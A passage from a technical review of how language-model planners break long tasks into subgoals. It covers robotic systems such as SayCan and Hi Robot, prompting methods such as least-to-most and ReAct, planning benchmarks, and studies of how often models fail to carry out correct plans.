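| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

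In a group of 15 instructions, each one accounts for about seven percentage points, so small differences between groups mean little. The overall change between kitchens is clearer. Moving to the real kitchen lowered the planner's score by 3 points and the complete system's by 14. For the instructions that spelled out the steps, the planner did equally well in both kitchens, but the share the robot carried out fell from 87% to 47%.

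"Long" here meant about ten skills. Fetching one object takes four, so the request for a fruit, a soda and a bag of chips takes twelve. The robot carried out 7 of the 11 correct long plans. If those plans averaged eight steps, its step accuracy was about 94.5% and its 50% step horizon was 12 steps. Eleven requests are too few for precise estimates, but these figures suggest that even with correct plans, execution errors would have kept this robot from doing much longer errands.

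The researchers also tested skills for opening, closing and filling a drawer, and added three worked examples to the prompt. Every plan was correct across 21 requests, but the robot carried out only 33% of them successfully. It often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully, and it never managed to put away both a coke and a pepsi. The value function did not predict these failures because, for drawers, it was a hand-written rule that counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. The perfect planning score is also less impressive because two of the three examples showed how to restock a drawer with orange juice.

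Ahn and colleagues tested what each half of the product contributed by removing them in turn. Without the value function, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. When the model wrote steps freely and the system matched each one to the nearest skill, much as in VirtualHome, the share was 74%. Most of the value function's benefit came from instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as a request to put the coke can on the far counter when the robot was already holding it. On these instructions, the full system planned 64% correctly, compared with 18% without the value function and 36% with free writing. On the long instructions, the three versions produced 11, 10 and 9 correct plans out of 15, differences too small to rank them. The value function seems to have helped the planner account for the robot's current situation, but there is little sign that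 it helped with longer tasks.

Removing the language model lowered performance far more. A learned policy given each full instruction completed none of the 101. A version that matched each instruction to the nearest command the policy knew completed 9%, all single-skill requests. SayCan also did worse with FLAN, a smaller model from Google. It planned 70% of the instructions correctly and carried out 61%, compared with 84% and 74% with PaLM, the model used in the main tests.

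The full system produced 16 wrong plans in the mock kitchen. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. These figures cover only planning errors, not execution failures such as dropped objects and half-closed drawers. The main failure on long instructions was choosing "done" too early, and the selection rule shows how this can happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user wants two sodas and the robot has delivered one. The language model gives "done" a probability of 0.60 and "find a pepsi" 0.05, while "done" has a fixed value of 0.1 and the value function rates the search at 0.90. The products are 0.060 and 0.045, so the robot stops. The low fixed value for "done" makes stopping less likely, and in one recorded run it did keep the robot going after the first can, but it isn't enough when the language model gives "done"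 a much higher probability than the next step.

### Adding feedback in words

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues measured how much SayCan gained from text reports of whether a skill had succeeded and which objects were visible. They compared versions with and without these reports over 120 evaluations in the kitchen, using the same skills and value functions. In some evaluations, people interfered with the robot to make sure a skill failed.

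Plain SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Reporting whether each skill had succeeded raised this to 48.7%, and adding a list of the objects in view raised it to 60.4%. Feedback helped most when someone interfered. In that case, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, while the version with both kinds of feedback completed 75% of them. Without interference, feedback still raised success on the same kind of task from 50% to 75%, because skills also fail when nobody interferes.

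People supplied the lists of objects, so the rise from 48.7% to 60.4% shows how much accurate perception would help the planner, not that the robot had it. In a simpler test with a robot arm at a table, software produced all the feedback. The success rate was 20% for a planner that got information about the table only at the start and 90% for one that received updates after every step. That test covered two tasks with ten runs each. The planner still sometimes ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that weren't there.

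### Programs in place of a list

Feedback helps a planner use its list of skills but doesn't add skills to it. If a user wants the coke can moved "a bit to the right", and no skill covers small sideways movements, SayCan can't produce a correct plan. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead has the language model write a short Python program for each request, which lets it specify an exact distance. For the coke can, the program runs a loop that moves the gripper towards the can and checks whether the can is between its fingers. Once it is, the program closes the gripper, reads its position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves the gripper there and lets go.

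A model that writes programs can also break a task down by calling functions that don't exist yet, such as one that stacks objects in order. The system detects each missing function and has the model write it, then does the same for any missing functions inside it. On 37 robotics programming problems, this method raised the share of correct solutions from 81% to 95% with the larger of two code-writing models. With the smaller model, the share rose from 54% to 57%, so the benefit seems to depend on the model already being able to write good functions.

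In a simulated tabletop test with new instructions and new objects, the programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks. A planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language completed 64%, and a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, without a language model planner, completed none. The programs also completed 62% of tasks that required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the ordinary-language planner couldn't attempt. Liang and colleagues showed the method on a kitchen robot too, but gave no success rates.

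With code, the model still works from a fixed list, but the items are lower-level. The program can only call the object detectors and movement commands that engineers have provided. The system also assumes that every instruction is feasible, so it lacks SayCan's check on whether the robot can carry out a step. The method struggled with requests much longer or more complex than its examples, such as building a house from blocks. Code-BT, a later system in the survey by Fu and colleagues, turns generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard form of robot controller, which can take in feedback as they run. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still identifies the connection to the physical world as the main bottleneck. Code consists of exact symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random, and depend on contact and calibration.

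### Free text sent to a learned policy

By 2025, the executor could be a *vision-language-action model*, which starts as a model trained on images and text and then learns from recordings of robots to produce movements. It accepts commands in ordinary words, so the planner no longer has to choose from a list. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model trained on images and text as the planner. The planner uses the camera images and the user's request to write a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the lower model, π₀, turns into movement. The planner writes a new command every second, or as soon as the user speaks.

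This frequent rewriting partly replaces separate checking and replanning. If the lettuce falls, the next image shows it on the table, and the planner can issue the same command again without a separate verifier. If the user says "that's not trash", the robot can put the bowl back down. The steps are also much smaller than SayCan's. People operated the robots by remote control, and the researchers cut the recordings into labeled pieces, most lasting one to three seconds. A large vision-language model then generated requests that could have led to each piece, and the planner learned to predict the label from the request and the image.

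The planner therefore learns to issue the kinds of command found in its training recordings, and no value function checks whether the robot can follow a command at that moment. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since each model learns what the other can do only from the training examples.

The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged how many of the planner's commands fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's score was on average over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI, used as the planner. GPT-4o chose from a list of common commands, as SayCan does, but it could see images and had no value function. It often misidentified objects or ordered the robot to pick something up while the gripper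 was full. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of choosing from a list, because Hi Robot's planner had trained on data from these tasks and GPT-4o had not.

A better test of the hierarchy compared the two-level system with a single model that was trained on the same recordings and invented requests but had no planner above it. The single model did worse, and when told to clear away only the yellowish things, it often cleared everything. But the two-level system had a second model of three billion parameters, so some of its advantage may come from size.

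When a human expert typed the commands in place of the planner, the lower model carried them out almost without error. Shi and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures came more from reasoning than from movement, the opposite of the 2022 results with drawers. But the expert could choose the commands most likely to work and avoid the robot's weak points, which a fixed plan can't do.

Later systems kept the text commands but arranged the models differently. In π₀.₅, the successor to π₀, a single model can write the next subtask in words and then produce the movements for it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses separate models for reasoning and movement. A model that turns text commands into movements can also receive the whole instruction at once, without subgoals. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained π₀.₅ on demonstrations of 16 simulated kitchen tasks, then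 ran it this way on the same tasks. Its success rate was 39.3% overall and 32.9% on the group of longest tasks.

Yin and colleagues then used decomposition only during training. A language model split each instruction into subtasks and put them in order. For packing a lunch, the subtasks were opening the box, adding the chicken and the apple in either order, and closing the box. The robot model practised in simulation and earned a reward for each subtask it completed in a valid order. Its success rate rose to 45.8%, compared with 41.9% for the best of three other reinforcement learning methods. The simulator could check every subtask exactly, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. Yin and colleagues didn't test π₀.₅ with written subgoals while it carried out tasks, so the study doesn't show how much they would have added.

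## Writing the plan in words before acting

SayCan and Hi Robot choose one subgoal at a time, and the robot acts before they choose the next. A language model can also write the whole plan before carrying it out. Researchers developed this approach mainly on puzzles and arithmetic, where a program can check the answers and there are no physical actions that could fail.

### Asking for the subproblems first

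In 2022 the usual way to get a language model to reason was *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the prompt contains a few problems with step-by-step solutions that the model imitates on a new problem. This often failed when the new problem needed more steps than the examples. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) added a separate request for the model to list easier subproblems first. The model then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

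One of their tests asks for the last letters of a list of words, joined together. For the list "drink, table, mop", the calls would go like this:

| Call | What the model receives, besides worked examples | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full list, to be split | "drink"; "drink, table"; "drink, table, mop" |
| 2 | "drink" | "k" |
| 3 | The previous answer and "drink, table" | "ke" |
| 4 | Both previous answers and the full list | "kep" |

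The last call can take "ke" from the previous answer and add one letter. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, least-to-most prompting got 94.0% of four-word lists right, compared with 84.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. On twelve-word lists, it got 74.0% right, compared with 31.8%. Each extra word therefore multiplied the success rate by about 0.97 with least-to-most prompting and 0.89 with chain-of-thought prompting. The model always split the lists correctly. Most errors came from joining the letters, as when the model added "w" to "dte" and got "dte" again.

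The gain was larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which models translate commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, becomes one jump and three looks. On commands with long action sequences, least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% accuracy, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. Both used the same 14 examples of how to translate a command, but only least-to-most prompting also included examples of how to split one. Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover everything the commands could mean, so the model only had to recombine what the prompt already contained.

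On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the two methods scored 62.4% and 60.9%. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems but better on those with five or more steps, where it scored 45.2% against 39.1%. When people wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. This suggests that planning was the harder part, unlike in SayCan's drawer tests, where every plan was correct but the robot usually failed. But a person who writes the subproblem "How long does each trip take?" has already worked out which quantity matters, leaving the model only arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that anyone who can break a problem down this way has essentially solved it.

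The prompts also worked poorly on other kinds of problems. Examples of how to divide arithmetic problems did not teach the model to divide a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

### A separate prompt for each kind of step

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each kind of step its own prompt. A *decomposer* writes one question at a time and names the *handler* that should answer it. A program sends the question to that handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and asks for the next question. This repeats until the decomposer writes an end marker. A handler can be another prompt, a further decomposition, or an ordinary program such as a search engine.

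One of their examples is the question of which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The decomposer first writes a question about which company manufactured it, and the handler searches a collection of documents and returns "Mack Rides". The decomposer then writes a question about which country Mack Rides is from, and the answer is "Germany". The second question includes the company's name, so the decomposer can't write it until the first has been answered.

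In another experiment, GPT-3 had to pick out, say, the third letter of every word in a list and join the letters. It was bad at finding the third letter of a word, so the handler for that step split it further, into numbering all the letters and then looking up number three. Accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew longer. Khot and colleagues also wrote the whole procedure, including the numbered letters, into a single chain-of-thought prompt. That version did worse, and its accuracy fell as the lists grew. Both versions followed the same plan, so the advantage came from making separate calls, each with a short input and examples of one skill.

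Some of the apparent gains in reasoning in these studies may come from better formatting. On GSM8K, Khot and colleagues raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% by adding a second call that only extracted the final number from the model's worked solution. The original method missed some answers because it looked for a fixed phrase before the answer, which the model did not always use.

Both methods need people to write examples of decomposition. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) replaces the examples with an instruction to make a plan that divides the task into subtasks, then carry out the plan. The model writes the plan and the solution in one response. Across ten datasets, a more detailed version of the instruction did better than earlier prompts without examples. On several arithmetic datasets, it matched chain-of-thought prompting with examples.

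### When the plan meets a room

In a kitchen or on a website, each action can reveal something the planner did not know, whereas an arithmetic problem stays the same while the model works on it. Suppose an agent in a text-based household simulation has to put a damp sponge on the table. The sponge is in a drawer, not beside the sink, where most people would look first.

An agent that plans before acting asks the model for the complete plan and gets four steps: take the sponge from beside the sink, wet it, carry it to the table and put it down. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a planner, which writes the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. If the executor finds no sponge beside the sink, the last three steps are still correct but the first is impossible, so the errand ends there unless the system can replan.

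*ReAct* (2022) prompts the model for one step at a time. It expands the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A piece of text chosen from L is a "thought", which changes nothing in the room but stays in the prompt for later steps. The model might write that sponges are usually near the sink and then go there. The simulator reports a tap, a bowl and a closed drawer, so the model writes that the sponge may be in the drawer and opens it. The wrong guess adds one action, and the model carries on. But no list shows what remains to be done. Once the model has the sponge, it has to work out again from the request that the sponge should be damp, and it may carry it to the table dry. A thought can contain a full plan, but nothing makes the later actions follow it.

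ADaPT (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a step only after the executor has failed at it. If the task is to put a wet sponge on the table, the executor first tries the whole task. If that fails, the planner divides it into finding a sponge, wetting it and putting it on the table. If the executor then fails to find the sponge, the planner splits only that step, into looking beside the sink and looking in the drawer. The plan becomes detailed only where the executor needs detail. But the method depends on noticing failures. If the executor picks up a dishcloth and reports that it has found the sponge, the planner never splits the step.

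Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts in ReAct help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task, and even replacing words with synonyms affected the results. Performance did not depend on alternating thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained.

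*Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026) compared four kinds of agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 100 ALFWorld tasks. ReAct completed 19% of the tasks. ReAcTree, which can handle any subgoal by acting, thinking or splitting it further, completed 24%, but a difference of five tasks is too small to mean much. The third agent used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and returns most often to the ones that turn out well. It searched over the whole task at once and completed 28%. The fourth agent used ReAcTree to set the subgoals and searched within each one, and it completed 65%.

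Neither subgoals nor search did much alone, which fits the earlier arithmetic, where subgoals save work by keeping each search short. But the search relied on a simulator to test each sequence and on the simulator's own reward to confirm that it worked before committing to it, and neither is available in a real kitchen.

### Models that reason before answering

The prompting results from 2022 and 2023 come from models that showed their working only when prompted. Later models are trained to reason at length before they answer, so the old percentages are a poor guide to their performance. Some of the gains probably carry over better than others. A reasoning model, for example, already thinks of subproblems without being told to. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced on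 block-stacking problems. The model often put every block on the table first and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. The prompt had not suggested these subgoals, which never need to be undone once they are reached.

The gain from separate calls with short inputs seems more likely to last because training models to reason does not replace it, although Khot and colleagues showed it only on models from before this training. Tools such as search engines also supply information that reasoning cannot produce.

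### Are the plans valid?

From 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan. Their benchmark PlanBench (2023) uses problems from automated planning. The model is given a starting state, a goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects, and it has to return the entire sequence of actions. In the best-known domain, Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Early models could not solve these problems reliably, even though PlanBench uses at most five blocks and no problem needs more than 16 steps.

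A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but replaces names such as "stack" and "on the table" with unrelated words. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure of the problem. Language models did much worse, and some solved none of the disguised problems. The critics concluded that the models matched patterns from similar text instead of working out what each action would lead to. This is a serious objection to the idea that human concepts make distant goals achievable, because a planner that depends on familiar names would fail on problems without them.

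Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed using the language model to generate candidate plans and external checkers to test them, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo. A checker is a program that contains the rules of the domain and reports any action in a plan whose conditions do not hold. The model then revises the plan until it passes. This is the case f = 0 in the earlier retry formula, where the verifier never accepts a failure. Every plan that passes is valid under the checker's rules, though the model may never produce one. The rules also have to match the world. In the locked-door example, a checker whose rules omit the lock will approve the route through the door.

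Corrêa and colleagues tested the critics' claim using newer models and harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. A validation program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. In the disguised versions of the tasks, they replaced all names with random strings.

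| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's performance collapses when the names are disguised, as the critics described, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly drops. Recognising the domains and relying on memory cannot explain most of Gemini's success. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguised names, but never the other four. In those other four, it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with ordinary names, compared with 7 of 104 in the four it often recognised.

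Familiar names still helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The names seem to reduce the computation this model needs, which is consistent with the argument about human concepts, but it can often solve the tasks without them. All the language models needed far more computing power than the conventional planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds.

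Results on PlanBench itself are less consistent. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that goes further than LLM-Modulo by having a conventional planner write the plan instead of the language model. The model translates the request into a formal description of the problem, the planner solves it, and a validator's error messages go back to the model for up to four rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems that two models solved, alone and inside this system.

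| PlanBench domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Taken alone, the GPT-5.4 results suggest that the critics were right in 2022 and still are, while the Gemini results suggest that the external planner no longer adds anything. GPT-5.4's low scores are suspicious because GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% on its own on the same benchmark. Differences in settings, such as how long a model reasons, may affect the scores more than differences in ability. The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer agreed with a reference plan, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times,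 the scores varied by 6 to 10 points.

The external planner can also make results worse. On long corridor puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% alone and 68% with the planner, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%. The planner also didn't help either model much with scheduling meetings or trips, which is hard because many constraints must be satisfied at once.

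Together these studies show that language models can do some planning, at least when the problem includes a complete list of actions and their effects. Few everyday requests include such a list. When a model plans an errand for a robot, it has to guess what the robot can do and where things are, and a plan that would pass any validator can still fail because a guess was wrong.

### Good next steps that lead nowhere

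Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They treat step-by-step reasoning as a *greedy* policy, which scores each available action and takes the highest-scoring one. They argue that such reasoning neglects consequences that appear only later.

Suppose action a scores 0.9 and leads to a dead end, while action b scores 0.6 and leads to a reward of 100. The greedy policy takes a and gets nothing. The loss has no upper limit, because the reward for b could be any size. Keeping several candidates at each step, a method called *beam search*, does not solve the problem. If the search keeps five candidates, five dead ends that score above 0.6 are enough to exclude b. A policy that looks one step further ahead takes the reward into account and chooses b. Wang and colleagues prove general versions of all three statements.

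The proofs show that such traps can exist but not how common they are. In them, the score can be unrelated to what happens later, whereas a language model's preferences come partly from text by people who knew how things had turned out. To see how often traps matter, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts, such as from Lost Gravity to its manufacturer and then to a country. The agent always received a part of the network that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. In tests with constructed traps, the greedy agent took the trap at its first step 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, and an agent that looked ahead 23.6%. After a first mistake, the greedy agent recovered in only 5.4% of cases. When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the strategies did equally well.

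Their remedy, FLARE, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a few possible actions.
2. The system simulates what could follow each one, three steps ahead by default.
3. The language model compares the resulting paths and scores them.
4. Each first action receives credit for the paths that began with it.
5. The agent takes the best first action and starts again from the new state.

Average accuracy across four models and two agent designs rose from 59.8% with greedy choice to 71.8% with FLARE on CWQ, the hardest of three question sets. On the other two, it rose from 78.2% to 89.9% and from 76.5% to 87.8%. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. Most of the remaining failures came from exploring too little, looping or stopping too early.

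These experiments are weaker evidence against reasoning in general than the title suggests. They used Llama and GPT-4o models that were not trained to reason at length, and a model with that training can consider consequences in its own text before it acts. In ALFWorld, FLARE raised ReAct's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without the explicit search. Many of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected also had more than a hundred steps, which would be hard to explain if the models never looked beyond the next step.

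Sokoban partly supports the objection. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and the best conventional planner, which searches ahead systematically, solved 22. But the model trailed by more in two other domains, including one about an elevator, where a wrong move only wastes time. Problem size probably accounts for part of the gap.

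### How large a subgoal should be

A plan can be too coarse for its executor or too fine for its planner. The earlier 60-step example, with ten possible actions per step and 100 phrases to choose each subgoal from, shows both. With m equal stretches, the total number of candidates is

100ᵐ + m × 10⁶⁰ᐟᵐ.

With three subgoals, the executor has to search stretches of 20 steps, and the total is about 3 × 10²⁰ candidates. Six subgoals reduce the total to about 10¹². With ten, the executor's work becomes trivial, but the planner has 10²⁰ plans to consider. If the planner needs to try only its three best phrases at each point, the best even division is twelve subgoals of five steps each, with about 1.7 million candidates. A planner with better guesses can use more, shorter subgoals, so the right size depends on both the planner and the executor.

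Few experiments vary step size directly. Khot and colleagues compared a coarse and a fine decomposition on questions about invented films and awards. The coarse version used one handler for every simple question, while the fine version used three, each dealing with one type of question and given more examples of it. The fine version was only marginally more accurate, and both did better than chain-of-thought prompting. But the fine version had more kinds of handler, not more steps, so the comparison gives little evidence about how long a step should be. The letter puzzle is clearer evidence that a step can be too coarse, because GPT-3 could not reliably find the third letter of a word until the researchers split that step in two.

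Evidence on plans that are too detailed is mostly indirect. Each extra subgoal adds a handover that can fail, and a detailed plan written in advance contains more guesses about what the planner has not seen. In the sponge errand, the model can still follow "find a sponge" when there is no sponge beside the sink, but it can't follow "take the sponge from beside the sink". Very small steps worked for the million-move Towers of Hanoi run because every call received the complete state and an exact rule. On websites, where neither is available, model-written plans had more subgoals than human-written ones and led to more actions.

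ADaPT splits a step only after the executor fails at it. This saves planning where the executor is strong, but the system wastes work on each failed attempt, which can also leave something broken. ReAcTree lets the model decide whether to split a step. In Kumar and colleagues' 100 tasks, the model chose to act without splitting only twice. One of those runs finished in four actions, and the other got stuck in a loop.

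## Carrying out the steps when the plan is already given

ADaPT responds to a failed step by planning it in more detail, which helps only if the step was too coarse. An executor may also fail at very simple steps. Researchers can measure how often this happens by supplying the plan and counting the remaining failures. Two studies did this, one with sums and one with websites, and both found that models often fail even when the plan is right. A third study examined records of failed runs and found that planning errors were the most common cause.

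### A plan made of dictionary words

In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models could solve short problems but failed on longer versions, and argued that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models must have known the correct plan, because they had followed it for many steps before going wrong. Sinha's group suspected that the models were making mistakes in carrying it out.

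To test how well models carry out a given plan, one experiment reduced a long task to looking up numbers and adding them. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, adds their numbers to a running total and replies with the new total. The words serve as the plan because they specify what to do and in what order. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task needs.

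An example in the prompt uses a smaller dictionary, in which apple is 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1. The last column adds an invented run with one mistake.

| Turn | Words received | Numbers to add | Correct total | Run with a mistake in turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, banana | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, grape | 7, −4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | kiwi, mango | 2, −1 | 9 | 10 |

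In turn 3 of the faulty run, the model correctly adds 1 to a total that was already wrong, so *turn accuracy* counts that turn as correct. *Task accuracy* counts the run as a failure from turn 2 onwards. In the main experiment, each turn contained one word, so each turn was a single step.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. By the step-horizon formula, a model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would reach that point at turn 69. Reaching it by turn 15 implies an average step accuracy of about 95%.

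Larger models carried out the steps correctly for more turns. This is surprising because people usually attribute a large model's advantage to its knowledge or its ability to solve harder problems, and this task requires neither.

In further tests, models that only had to look up a number, or only had to add two numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and had to add it to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date while doing something else. Some errors were only in formatting, though, as around a tenth of the answers broke the required format. Qwen3-8B did so more often because it tried to write out the addition inside the answer.

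### Mistakes left in the model's input

The formula also assumes that step accuracy stays constant, but turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. The growing input could have caused this, or the model's earlier mistakes could have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

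When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect under the same condition. But accuracy fell in all of them as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. The paper calls this effect *self-conditioning*. It probably happens because language models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text. This lets them pick up a task from a few correct examples in the prompt, and may also lead them to follow a series of wrong answers with another.

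Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early. A run counts as successful only until its first mistake, and the input contains no earlier mistakes that could have caused that one. The effect matters for systems that keep going after an error, as most practical systems do. The earlier retry calculation assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a retry may be less likely to succeed than the first attempt if the failed attempt stays in the prompt.

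The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimate that the agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because the obstacle that caused it is still there, and Sinha and colleagues can't rule this out without controlled histories.

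The effect disappeared when the researchers turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained the model to get answers right rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started fresh each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the model did not refer to its earlier answers.

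Gemma 3 still showed the effect when prompted to reason step by step, although this was hard to test cleanly. Changing only an earlier answer would make it contradict the reasoning above it, so the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning as well. When told to recheck the total every turn, Gemma 3 improved at first, but its accuracy collapsed as the checks filled up its input. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

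A simpler remedy worked better for Gemma 3. The researchers kept only the most recent turns in the input, which removed old mistakes. This is possible because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. MAKER relied on the same property in the Towers of Hanoi, but few practical tasks have it.

### Two thousand steps in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn. For each model, they searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% used for the runs of many turns. The last column of the table gives each result as an error rate, assuming every step is equally likely to fail.

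| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These errors remained in the final answer, and the models may have corrected others while reasoning. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each, so the small gap between Claude and Grok means little. Reasoning made a much clearer difference. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100.

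A sum is an unusual long task because a model could in principle add all the numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably need more sequential work. The pattern was similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but the models could handle much longer chains with it.

In another experiment, they varied the size of each step by changing how many additions the model did per turn, while keeping the total fixed. Qwen3-32B did worse when it had many short turns. Gemma 3 12B did best with very short or very long turns, and badly with those in between. No step size was best for both models, although the task and the plan were identical.

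The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real tasks. Each step of the sum has one correct action, whereas a web page may offer hundreds of actions, and several plans may work. Their measure also gives no credit for noticing and repairing a mistake. They say their results describe current models, and that training on the task could change those results. An ordinary program could also do these sums without error, and a model with access to tools could use one, but the researchers reply that some steps in real tasks are too vague to turn easily into a program, and that a model also has to be reliable to call the right tools.

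### Human plans on live websites

Carrying out a plan on a website takes more judgement than looking up a number. Aghzal and colleagues took their 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that runs on real websites. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run of each task has to pass through. gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these points into short written plans, which the researchers corrected by hand.

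One task on the Six Flags website is to find the deals at Great Escape, an amusement park. The human plan has two subgoals: go to the park's page, then go to its ticket store. The executor has to work out which menus and buttons lead there.

gpt-5-nano completed 38.5% of these human plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The plans averaged about three subgoals, so if subgoals failed independently and equally often, each would have succeeded about 73% of the time. That is far below the accuracy of the models doing sums, but each subgoal here took more than two actions and involved several choices.

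Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck, since almost two thirds of tasks failed even with a correct plan. That is reasonable for this executor, but better planning might still raise the success rate above 36.4%, because human plans are short and some of their subgoals may be too coarse for a weak executor. When the model's own natural-language plans split a human subgoal into smaller ones, 68% of the splits made a previously unexecutable subgoal executable. However, splitting a subgoal that was already compact could make it harder to carry out.

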